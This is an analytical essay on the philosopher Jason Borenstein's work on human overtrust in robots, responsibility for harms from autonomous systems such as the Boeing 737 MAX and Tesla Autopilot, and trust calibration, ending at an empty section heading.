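# Jason Borenstein on trust, responsibility and deference to autonomous systems

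## What does Borenstein mean by overtrust, and how good is the evidence for it?

Jason Borenstein is a philosopher and engineering ethicist at Georgia Tech in Atlanta. He writes about care robots, self-driving cars and the duties of the engineers behind them. His CV lists a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Miami, and he became director of Georgia Tech's graduate research ethics programmes in 2006. In March 2023 he left to direct the programme on ethical and responsible research at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. The posting was to last one year, according to Georgia Tech's *Jason Borenstein, Ph.D., appointed as Program Director for Ethical and Responsible Research* (2023). An undated Georgia Tech staff profile lists him as director of the graduate programmes.

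Borenstein has co-written most of his work on autonomous systems. His main co-authors on trust in robots are Alan Wagner, of Penn State's aerospace engineering department, and the roboticist Ayanna Howard, who is now president of Spelman College, according to PBS News' *Exploring an AI reboot and the ethics that surround it* (2026). He has also written with Joseph Herkert and Keith Miller about self-driving cars and the Boeing 737 MAX, and with the roboticist Ronald Arkin about robots that nudge people towards better behaviour.

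In these texts, Borenstein and his co-authors argue that people tend to rely on machines too much, that the people and institutions behind a machine are responsible for the harm it does, and that trust in a machine should match what it can do. The advice about trust depends largely on the first claim, since it would hardly matter if people already matched their trust to a machine's abilities. Experiments can test that first claim because it is about behaviour.

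### What counts as overtrust

Research on trust in machines usually starts from a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See, *Trust in Automation*. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues report in *Overtrusting robots* that Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Overtrust is then "poor calibration in which trust exceeds system capabilities".

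Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, found Lee and See's definition too weak for robots. Lee and See had factories in mind, where misplaced trust may stop the assembly line but rarely endangers the person who trusts, whereas a robot can injure its user. Borenstein and his co-authors therefore require that the person takes a risk, either because they think the robot can do something it cannot, or because they expect it to reduce the risk more than it will. Their example of a false belief about function is a parent who lets a child climb a jungle gym in a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the limbs, thinking it will protect the child from a fall. Their example of taking on too much risk is a patient who overexerts themselves because the device seems to have restored a lost ability.

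Later that year, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) described the mistake differently in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, a magazine column for computer scientists. In their account, a person overtrusts a robot when they misunderstand the risk of an action, underestimating the chance that the robot will make a mistake, the loss if it does, or both.

These definitions mostly cover the same cases, but they sometimes disagree. A parent who knows exactly what an exoskeleton can do, but not how badly a fall in one could injure a child, overtrusts by the column's definition but not by Lee and See's. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot vacuum cleaner can climb stairs, but risks nothing by believing it, overtrusts only by Lee and See's definition.

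The column's version has the advantage of being quantifiable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent is deciding whether to let a child climb stairs in an exoskeleton. The climb is worth 5 units to the family, on a scale that also measures injuries. The parent puts the chance of a fall at 1 in 100 and the harm from a fall at 200 units. The expected loss, meaning the probability of the harm times its size, is 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is less than 5, so the parent says yes. If the true chance of a fall is 1 in 20, the true expected loss is 0.05 × 200 = 10, and the parent should have said no. The answer should also have been no if the parent was right about the chance but a fall would do 1,000 units of harm, because the expected loss is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

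Underestimating the risk does not always change the decision. If the true chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is 4, double what the parent thinks, but the parent is still right to say yes. So to identify overtrust, a researcher needs to know both what the person believed the risk was and what it actually was, not just what the person decided. The robot studies that Borenstein and his co-authors rely on hardly ever establish both.

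Automation bias is closely related to overtrust. Wagner and colleagues use the term for people's tendency to defer to automated technology when other information conflicts with it. Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, mention drivers who followed GPS directions into lakes and off cliffs, and who could presumably see the water. Complacency differs from overtrust in that a complacent user stops watching the machine, whereas, for Aroyo and colleagues, an overtrusting user actively credits it with abilities it lacks. These boundaries are not firm, and participants in a 2020 workshop on overtrust, after which Aroyo and colleagues wrote their article, found it hard to agree on necessary and sufficient conditions for it.

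### Do people keep following a robot that has failed?

"People tend to overtrust autonomous systems," Borenstein and colleagues write at the start of their 2017 chapter, and they first support this claim with a list of accidents. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995 when its autopilot malfunctioned after 34 hours in use. Air France flight 447 crashed into the ocean in 2009, killing 228 people, after its crew relied on faulty airspeed readings. In 2013 Asiana flight 214 crashed on its approach to San Francisco, and US investigators concluded that overreliance on automation had played an important role. Such cases prove that relying on automation can be deadly, but they can't establish that people tend to overtrust it, because nobody compiles the voyages on which a crew safely relied on a working autopilot, or those on which a crew overrode one and had an accident.

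Showing a tendency requires experiments, and the experiment that Borenstein and his co-authors return to most often used a mock fire. Paul Robinette ran it for his doctorate with Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Howard and Wagner. Borenstein was not an author of the resulting paper, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016).

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. They did not know what the study was about, or that a hidden researcher was steering the robot. In some runs the robot first led the volunteer into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice. The researchers then filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an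 alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was lit with red LEDs and its white arms were pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those people to ignore it. The sample is small, but the result is so one-sided that a larger sample isn't needed. With 13 out of 13 following, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the true rate among similar people who have seen the robot fail above 75%.

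The result is hard to interpret, because following the robot may have been a sensible choice. It was pointing at a real exit, and the way back led through smoke. A wrong turn on the way to a meeting room is also rather weak evidence about whether a robot can find a fire exit. The volunteers knew they were in a university study, and may have assumed that no experimenter would send them into a fire. The experiment compared a good robot with a bad one, but not with a human guide or a lit sign, so it leaves open how much of the obedience had to do with robots. The robot's own sign seems to have mattered, since several participants said afterwards that it made the robot look more legitimate (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017, *Piggybacking Robots*). Robinette and his co-authors call it concerning that people believed in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it make mistakes in a related task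 (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*).

Some smaller exploratory runs avoid part of this problem. In one variant, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Obeying it was plainly a mistake, but most participants in that variant still did not leave the way they had come in.

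The 2018 column, though, counts people who stayed with the robot together with people who followed it. Wagner and colleagues write that 95% of participants "either followed the robot's guidance or stood by the robot". Someone who stands next to a robot in a smoky corridor may be deferring to it, or may just be confused. The 95% cannot come from the main experiment, where the figure was 100%. It fits 40 of the 42 volunteers Georgia Tech counts across all the runs.

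The best evidence of a false belief is what participants said when the researchers asked why they had followed the robot. Most answered that the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody could or would program it to lead people astray. Believing this is overtrust in the column's sense, an underestimate of the chance of failure. But Borenstein and colleagues report in the 2017 chapter that many participants also reasoned that they must have trusted the robot because they had followed it. Trust inferred in this way adds little independent evidence to the behaviour itself.

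Earlier virtual studies had nearly the opposite results. According to the chapter, participants who saw the robot make a mistake mostly chose not to follow it in the emergency that came next. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments of this type, in which people navigate a virtual maze and choose whether to use the robot as a guide. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the general pattern, in which people abandon a system after seeing it err, sometimes even when it still does better than the alternative. This can lead to undertrust, and it is hard to reconcile with any claim that people simply tend to trust machines too much.

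The Georgia Tech roboticists looked for ways to repair lost trust. They tested 319 people in a simulated office evacuation with a robot that made a mistake and then apologised, promised to do better or gave further reasons to trust it. Each of these could work if the robot did it when asking the person to trust it again, but none worked straight after the mistake.

The same group of researchers found aversion in simulations and obedience in a building. To explain the difference, they suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of a realistic emergency. The repair experiment hints at another, more speculative explanation. In the building, the robot lit up and began to point just when people needed to decide, which may have given them a fresh reason to trust it. The wider literature does not settle the matter. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*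 (2020) cites some studies in which a robot's performance raises or lowers trust and others in which people quickly come to overtrust automated systems.

People can also keep complying with a robot after they come to trust it less. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Maha Salem and co-workers in which a home robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests, such as asking people to pour orange juice into a flower pot. The errors made the robot seem less reliable and less trustworthy, but had no effect on whether people did as it asked. Booth and colleagues add that Salem's participants were less willing to carry out requests that they could not undo. Politeness or curiosity could explain their compliance when little was at stake as well as overtrust could.

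### Letting the robot in

The other experiment in the 2018 column took place at Harvard in March 2016. Booth and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two student dormitories, where signs told residents not to admit strangers, and had it ask passers-by to let it in. The column reports that groups admitted the robot about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when it was carrying food. Both figures are roughly right (10 of 14 groups, and 16 of 21 individuals, which is 76%). The column leaves out that only 3 of 16 individuals admitted the robot when it wasn't presented as a food-delivery robot.

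Most people who met the unexplained robot alone did not let it in. People were more likely to do so when they were in a group, or when the robot carried a box of cookies and seemed to be making a delivery. The experiment had no human courier, so we don't know whether people would have treated one differently. Booth and colleagues do mention a US government report that shows people can be too willing to let other people in, since undercover agents talked or walked their way past airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

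The most striking result is that people who suspected the robot of being a bomb threat usually let it in anyway. The column reports this as 13 of 15 participants, but the original study counts 15 trials, some with individuals and some with groups, and the robot got help in 13 of them. Overtrust is an odd explanation for most of these cases. Booth and colleagues define it as a belief that the robot will not deceive anyone or put them at risk, and a person who has a bomb in mind does not obviously believe that. They tentatively attribute the behavior to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes that somebody else will deal with the problem. They also count every successful entry as overtrust by definition, including the case of a student who helped the robot only to share the video on Snapchat.

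One result does favour the trust explanation. Participants rated their general trust in autonomous systems on a five-point scale, and those who gave higher ratings were more likely to help (a correlation of 0.38). But this experiment and the mock fire are both about a decade old, and few participants can have had much practice with robots in corridors and doorways. Booth and colleagues allow that some people may have complied because the situation was new to them.

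Medicine offers evidence closer to what the definition requires, because a decision can often be checked against a correct answer. In their 2018 survey article, Borenstein and colleagues cite research on mammography, where doctors who trust a cancer-detection system too much may overlook certain types of cancer. They also cite a systematic review of software that advises clinicians, which discusses how occasional wrong advice can make expert users reverse their decisions. A doctor who drops a correct judgement because a program contradicts it is a very clear case of automation bias. Such cases are evidence that experts sometimes defer when they should not, but they don't show how often experts wrongly ignore good advice.

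### What parents and clinicians say about exoskeletons

Borenstein's own data come from surveys. In January 2017 he, Wagner and Howard advertised an online questionnaire in Facebook groups on assistive technology and special-education technology, and in support groups for parents of children with special needs. Within two days they had 97 responses from parents of children with movement disabilities. They asked parents how much they would trust their child to handle a risky situation, "such as climbing stairs", while wearing an exoskeleton. About 9% would trust the child completely, 53% would typically trust the child, 22% had some concern but would still trust the child, and 16% were somewhat or very concerned. Exoskeletons at the time could give only limited help with slow walking under controlled conditions, and one manufacturer, Ekso Bionics, explicitly warned against using its devices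 on stairs.

Borenstein and colleagues conclude from this, with some hedging, that "Parents seem to think the technology will protect their child from harm" even where it cannot. The question does not support that conclusion because, as they point out, it is about trust in the child. They also did not ask how much the parent would trust the same child on the same stairs without the device. Without that baseline, we cannot tell whether the exoskeleton made parents more trusting, less trusting or neither. Parents' answers may simply reflect what they know about their children. A later analysis of the same answers fits this reading, since parents who rated their child as less adventurous reported more trust, though the correlation was weak (0.28).

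The evidence for overtrust also includes parents' answers about which activities their child would try in an exoskeleton. Parents ticked 185 boxes in total, and 102 of those were for running, climbing or jumping, which the devices could not safely support. But a parent who ticks "run" is predicting what a child would do, perhaps anxiously. One wrote, "I would be afraid that it would give her false confidence". This parent recognized the danger of overtrust, so shouldn't be counted as an example of it.

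The sample is also peculiar. About three quarters of the respondents were men, and two thirds had a master's or other advanced degree. Three quarters said their child had already used an exoskeleton, at a time when access was expensive. The researchers had expected recruitment to take weeks. Because the survey was anonymous, they could not fully rule out that some people had filled it in more than once. They list this as a limitation, and also note that parents' survey answers may not match what they do.

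In late 2017 the team put similar questions to 78 clinicians who treat children with movement disabilities. The clinicians' mean trust was 2.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.5 for the parents, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This is the better study because it at least includes a comparison. If the clinicians know the risks, then perhaps the parents are too trusting.

That argument depends on treating the clinicians' answers as the standard of accuracy, and there is little reason to do so. Only about a quarter of the clinicians worked with children who used exoskeletons. They also answered a different question from the parents, who had one particular child and a risky situation in mind. The clinicians judged whether "a child" would use the device safely outside the clinic, without being told whether an adult would be watching. Someone judging children in general, including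 reckless ones, might well give a lower number than a parent thinking of a cautious nine-year-old.

Splitting the answers by experience gives the most interesting result in either survey:

| Mean trust in the child (1 to 5) | Had experience with exoskeletons | Had none |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 3.77 (72 people) | 2.85 (24 people) |
| Clinicians | 2.50 (20 people) | 2.33 (58 people) |

Parents counted as experienced if their child had used an exoskeleton, and clinicians if they worked with children who used one. Experienced parents were clearly more trusting than inexperienced ones, but experience made no significant difference among clinicians. Parents and clinicians without experience did not differ significantly either. The gap between parents and clinicians therefore comes mainly from the families who had tried the device.

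This could be overtrust developing, with parents relaxing after the machine works well in a few supervised sessions. It fits equally well with parents learning, correctly, that their child can cope. The causation could also run the other way, if parents who already trust the machine are the ones who sign their children up. Borenstein and colleagues call for longitudinal studies that track how users' trust changes over time, which would help show what causes what. Researchers would also need to record how often children fall to find out whether the trust is excessive.

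## Who is responsible when an autonomous system does harm?

When people rely too much on a machine and it hurts someone, its maker can often blame the user for not paying attention. Borenstein and his co-authors do not think this absolves the maker. Their view of responsibility starts from a disagreement with an older article about the Ford Pinto.

### The Pinto and the Rules

The Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, had a rear fuel tank that could rupture when the car was hit from behind at low speed. Ford's engineers knew this from crash tests and approved the design anyway, according to *The Boeing 737 MAX* (Herkert, Borenstein and Miller, 2020).

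In 1981 the philosopher Richard De George asked what engineers in that position ought to do. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) summarise his answer in *Self-Driving Cars*. He held that engineers must meet the safety standards of their time and that customers have a right to know how safe a car is. He also listed conditions under which an engineer may warn the public, and stricter ones under which an engineer must. But he did not think engineers should generally have to challenge their managers, since this could end their careers, and he gave regulators the main duty to correct unsafe designs.

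Borenstein and colleagues reject that last step. The Pinto met the rear-collision standards of its day, so a regulator who only enforced them would have allowed it. Standards also tend to lag behind new technology, and a company that waits for a regulator or a lawsuit may act only after people have died. These are good reasons to think that regulators are not enough, but they don't really address De George's worry about careers. Borenstein and colleagues say that designers must accept their share of responsibility "even in the face of external pressure from management", but they don't explain why an employee should risk their career to do so.

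Professional codes tell engineers to put public safety first, but give them little help with particular cases. Borenstein and colleagues therefore turn to "Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts", known as the Rules, which a group of computing professionals, engineers and ethicists around Miller drew up. A computing artifact is, roughly, anything that runs a program. In paraphrase, the Rules are:

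1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with each other and with people who knowingly use it.
2. This responsibility is not a fixed sum. Nobody's part shrinks simply because more people are involved, and each person answers for the effects that he or she could reasonably foresee.
3. People who knowingly use an artifact are morally responsible for that use.
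4. Nobody can responsibly design, deploy or use an artifact without a reasonable effort to take account of the sociotechnical systems around it, meaning the people, organisations, rules and infrastructure it works among.
5. People who design, deploy, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it, whether openly or by implication.

Rule 2 is meant to block the familiar excuse that other people were involved too. Suppose ten engineers read a test report that describes a dangerous fault, and all ten let it pass. Under Rule 2, each is as responsible as a single engineer who had done the same thing. If blame were divided among them instead, each would carry a tenth of it, and a company could reduce each person's guilt by involving more people in the decision.

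The rule leaves another way to avoid responsibility, because it ties responsibility to what each person could foresee. An engineer who sees only a small part of a design can foresee less of what it will do. A company can't reduce each engineer's responsibility by hiring more engineers, but it can by telling them less about the design. One could blame whoever organised the work that way, but none of the five rules deals with this directly.

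The word "knowingly" creates a similar problem in Rule 3. Borenstein and colleagues point out that passengers in a self-driving car may not know when or how to intervene, especially in a crisis.

### Collisions without a faulty part

How much a driver should know and do depends on the car. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
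|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing significant | Drives |
| 1 | Helps with steering or speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Helps with both steering and speed | Watches the road and stays in charge |
| 3 | Drives and watches the road in some conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives in some conditions, even if the human ignores a request to take over | Need not supervise in those conditions |
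| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Need not drive at all |

The big change comes between Levels 2 and 3, when the job of watching the road passes from the human to the system. A driver who looks away at Level 2 is failing at that job, but this is much less clear at Level 3. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) write in *Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics* that a Level 3 driver must supervise the car, although the SAE table they reproduce assigns the monitoring to the system.

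In this later paper they imagine two cars side by side on a congested highway. Car A, at about Level 2 or 3, is trying to reach the exit. Car B, at about Level 3 or 4, is trying to join from the ramp. Both cars have vehicles close in front and behind, so the two are competing for the same gap and one has to give way. They could negotiate if they could communicate, but their makers are rivals and may not have agreed on how. Someone would also have to decide which car gets priority, and whether human drivers must respect that decision. The driver of Car A might grab the wheel at any moment, or be looking elsewhere when the car needs help.

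The cars could collide even if both work as designed, so an investigator looking for a faulty part, like the Pinto's fuel tank, might not find one. Borenstein and colleagues conclude that engineers and regulators must examine the traffic as well as the individual car. Under Rule 4, each manufacturer should have thought about cars like the other's. It's less clear how they could do this well without sharing information they want to keep secret.

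Radio links between cars or a central controller at each junction might help, but Borenstein and colleagues expect these to create new problems, such as openings for hackers. They draw on Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are bound to happen occasionally in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little slack. This idea is in tension with their emphasis on designers' responsibility, because if some accidents will happen however careful the designers are, it is hard to see what they did wrong, except build the system at all. Borenstein and colleagues raise that possibility, and suggest that better railways might be a more practical way to improve transport.

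They write that it makes no sense to hold the cars' technology responsible for a crash, "at least at the present level of sophistication for AI". They do not explain what kind of sophistication would change this. Better driving alone would presumably not be enough, since a system can drive well without understanding why it should avoid hurting people.

### Four decisions about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a better test of the Rules than an imagined traffic jam, because investigators have established a good deal about who decided what. In December 2010, Airbus announced a version of its A320 with larger, more efficient engines. Boeing had been planning a completely new aircraft, but to keep up with Airbus it decided to update the 737, which first flew in the 1960s.

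The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines higher and farther forward on the wings. Herkert and colleagues explain that this changed the aerodynamics, and in some conditions the nose could pitch up until the aircraft stalled. To prevent this, Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one, and Boeing did not tell pilots that the program existed.

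On 29 October 2018 the sensor malfunctioned on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS forced the nose down 26 times in 10 minutes, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing then sent airlines a bulletin on how to respond to faulty sensor readings. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after the same kind of malfunction, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll to 346.

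The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had delegated much of its checking to Boeing, which by 2018 was certifying 96% of its own work. In its safety analysis, Boeing underestimated how strongly MCAS could move the tail, did not account for repeated activations and understated the danger of a failure, which allowed a design with a single sensor to be approved. Boeing also increased MCAS's power without properly updating the analysis or notifying the FAA. This counts against De George's view, since a regulator can hardly bear the main duty to correct unsafe designs if the manufacturer does most of the checking.

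With so many people involved, it can seem that nobody in particular was to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. According to *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, Dennis Thompson, one of the first to describe it, had governments in mind, where many officials contribute to a policy and it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome.

Herkert and colleagues distinguish a broad and a narrow reading of the problem. On the broad reading, responsibility is hard to assign because many people and decisions contributed to the harm. The narrow reading also requires that each decision alone be harmless, or far less harmful than the combination. Each person is then less culpable than someone who had made all the decisions. Herkert and colleagues adopt the broad reading because they think some of the MAX decisions were so bad that a competent engineer should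 have seen the implications without knowing the whole picture.

They list four decisions: to reposition the engines, to mask the resulting instability with MCAS, to rely on one sensor, and not to inform pilots or train them properly. They say that at least the first three were arguably fundamental errors of engineering judgement, but the four decisions look quite different from one another.

Moving the engines was dangerous only if Boeing failed to deal with the effect on handling, so this decision fits the narrow reading. Correcting the handling with software was riskier. Herkert and colleagues compare it to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that used software in place of the hardware safety locks of earlier models and gave six patients massive overdoses. Still, a well-tested program with reliable inputs might have been acceptable.

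Relying on a single sensor is much harder to excuse, since sensors fail, and a Boeing engineer had raised the issue in an email in 2015. Someone who approved the single sensor after reading an analysis that understated the program's power might have a partial excuse, but not someone who knowingly increased that power and left the analysis uncorrected. Keeping the pilots uninformed was wrong whatever anyone else at Boeing did, and it is hard to reconcile with Rule 5.

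So the narrow reading explains part of the case, and Herkert and colleagues seem to see its appeal. Near the end of their paper, they write that small and probably well-intended decisions by individual engineers can combine into a large tragedy. Each engineer's blame depends on what he or she knew, which Herkert and colleagues leave to the courts to determine.

### The pilots and the engineers

The journalist and pilot William Langewiesche ultimately blamed the pilots. According to Herkert and colleagues, he argued that MCAS produced a variant of a simple problem, in which the tail's trim moves when it should not. He thought more experienced pilots could have handled it with customary procedures, even if they had never heard of MCAS, but these pilots ended up flying too fast at low altitude. Langewiesche admitted that Boeing had made serious mistakes, but he thought the crashes resulted from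 airlines that cut costs by using inexperienced pilots, and from regulators who let them.

Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an A320 on the Hudson River in 2009, replied that poor training is a worldwide problem but does not excuse a "death trap". He had experienced both accident sequences in a simulator. He wrote that they began with confusing airspeed and altitude readings that hid what MCAS was doing, unlike the start of a classic trim failure.

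Sullenberger has the stronger argument. Preliminary findings indicated that the Ethiopian crew had followed Boeing's checklist and still could not control the plane. Ethiopia's later report, which cleared the pilots and the airline, deserves some caution because the government owns the airline. But Indonesian investigators held Boeing and the FAA primarily responsible, even though they also put some of the blame on the Lion Air pilots and maintenance crews. Even if Langewiesche is right that excellent pilots would have survived, Boeing was selling the MAX to airlines around the world and could foresee that some of their pilots would be inexperienced. Under Rule 1, designers are answerable for foreseeable pilot errors.

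A different objection is that Herkert and colleagues expect too much of engineers. They want engineering courses to foster moral courage, the courage to act on one's moral convictions. Dekker, Layson and Woods (2022), in *Repentance as Rebuke*, reply that if engineers need moral courage just to do their jobs, the system around them has already failed, and heroism by front-line engineers won't reliably repair it. They add that engineers usually adopt their employer's goals as their own, so they may have no unspoken objections to voice.

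Their main example is an FAA safety engineer, the most experienced in the Seattle office, who was not involved with MCAS until after the first crash. He could not have spoken up about a program nobody had asked him to assess. This is a strong objection to relying on individual courage, but Herkert and colleagues also call for better complaint channels inside companies and more support from engineering societies. The engineer's case also does not excuse the people at Boeing who knew about the single sensor.

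### If nobody could have foreseen the harm

MCAS did not learn. Given a false reading, it did what Boeing had built it to do, so an engineer could have predicted the result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines are different. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A learning machine can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways its maker cannot predict. If its user can't predict them either, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

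Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if such a weapon commits a war crime, it may be unfair to blame programmers who could not predict its choice or a commander who did not make that choice, and that punishing the machine makes little sense. He concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

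This is a problem for Rule 1, which covers foreseeable effects. If nobody could have foreseen what a learning system would do, the rule seems to make nobody responsible for it. Borenstein and colleagues come closest to answering this when they say it is "not defensible to abandon the idea of moral responsibility" merely because it is hard to determine who was responsible. But Matthias claimed that in some cases there is no responsible person for an investigation to find.

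The Rules provide a basis for a better answer. Rule 1 makes people responsible for the artifact and its foreseeable effects. People who choose to release a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict can know that they are taking a risk. Rule 4 requires a reasonable effort to understand the system's surroundings, so a company that skipped the relevant tests cannot use the excuse that nobody foresaw the problems those tests would have revealed.

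Whether a harm is foreseeable also depends on how specifically one describes it. In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that 15 more would follow over the fleet's expected 45-year life if nobody fixed the flight control problem. The FAA could not have known which flights would crash, or when, but it could foresee roughly one crash every three years. The maker of a learning system may likewise foresee that the system will sometimes kill someone without being able to foresee how.

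Taken too far, though, this answer makes manufacturers responsible for every harm involving their products. Designers can foresee that any popular model of car will be involved in deaths, but we do not usually think this makes them blameworthy. The Rules would need a way to separate acceptable risks from culpable ones, and the word "reasonable" does not provide it. Borenstein and colleagues admit that the scope of "foreseeable use" is problematic and that foreseeable use can differ from intended use. They do not specify how likely a harm must be, or how precisely a designer must be able to describe it, for it to count as foreseeable.

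The law can avoid part of this difficulty by making someone pay without proof of fault. Puro (2026), in *When AI takes the wheel, who's responsible?*, describes three approaches that the legal scholar Gregory Keating thinks courts and legislators might take. The first resembles the old rule that the owner of a trespassing cow pays for the grass it eats. The second would require every self-driving car to carry its own insurance. Under the third, courts would judge the car as if it were a human driver and then decide whether its design was defective. The first two could compensate victims even when nobody foresaw the harm, but they would not show that anyone deserved blame, so Matthias's responsibility gap would remain.

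### Benavides v. Tesla

A recent Florida case shows how courts treat foreseeable misuse. The facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. He pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 miles per hour on a road where Autopilot would have held it to 45. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but gave no warning and did not apply its emergency brakes.

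In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The other 67% fell to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A court has to divide fault into shares that add up to 100%, but under Rule 2, moral responsibility cannot be divided this way. McGee's carelessness may reduce what Tesla owes in compensation, but it does not make Tesla's own conduct any better.

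The best evidence against Tesla is its own data. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. Tesla had a record of this misuse, so it hardly needed to foresee it, yet it did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. Tesla also instructed drivers in the owner's manual to use Autopilot's steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but let them switch it on elsewhere.

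McGee also fits Rule 3. He acknowledged that he had known it was his job, not the car's, to react to stop signs. It is less clear whether he overtrusted the car. The plaintiffs quoted him as believing it would stop for a parked car, but the parties disagreed about what he had expected.

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and that no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that he might have been distracted and crashed even without Autopilot. This is a serious objection, and the Rules offer little help with it. A company can wrongly do nothing about misuse it foresees, but a particular accident might have happened anyway.

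Florida law makes "foreseeable" more specific than the Rules do. Under one of its two tests for a defective design, plaintiffs must show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. Benavides's estate and Angulo proposed three improvements: software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups reply that none of these was customary in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for phantom threats. The worry about phantom threats does not apply to blocking Autopilot on roads where Tesla already told people not to use it.

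The business groups also argue that Florida law bars punitive damages against a manufacturer that complied with all industry standards. That rule would give the standards of the time even more weight than De George did, since he treated them as a minimum. Borenstein and his co-authors would presumably answer that the Pinto also met the standards of its time.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced a brief arguing that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation,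 according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

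## How much should people trust an autonomous system, and who must make that possible?

Courts usually deal with misplaced trust after it has hurt someone. Borenstein and his co-authors want to prevent misplaced trust through trust calibration, which means matching a person's trust to what a system can do in a given situation.

Distrusting automated systems by default is not safe, and neither is trusting them too much. Herkert and colleagues point out that pilots who trust a system too little may add risk by intervening, while those who trust it too much may notice a problem too late to act.

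The 737 MAX pilots had a more basic problem, because Boeing had not told them about MCAS, a program that could push the plane's nose down. Their lives depended on MCAS, but they could not form any view of it. They could only trust or distrust Boeing. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* broadens calibration to cover such cases by requiring that trust also match the intentions of the people who built a system and the methods by which the system carries them out. A pilot who knew exactly how often aircraft software fails would still have been badly calibrated in this sense if they assumed that Boeing would tell them about a program like MCAS.

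Trust in a machine's ability also has to vary with the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car and its owner would each make the following dangerous mistakes over a million manoeuvres:

| | Car | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 990,000 motorway manoeuvres | 10 | 50 |
| 10,000 left turns across traffic | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 51 |

A driver who asks only whether the car is better overall will let it do everything, which results in 20 mistakes. If a scare at a junction makes the driver stop using the system altogether, the total rises to 51. If taking over causes no mistakes itself, the best policy is to let the car handle the motorway and take over for left turns, which the car does badly. That brings the total down to 11. But if the 10,000 handovers caused more than 9 extra mistakes, the driver would do better to leave the turns to the car.

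### The handover problem

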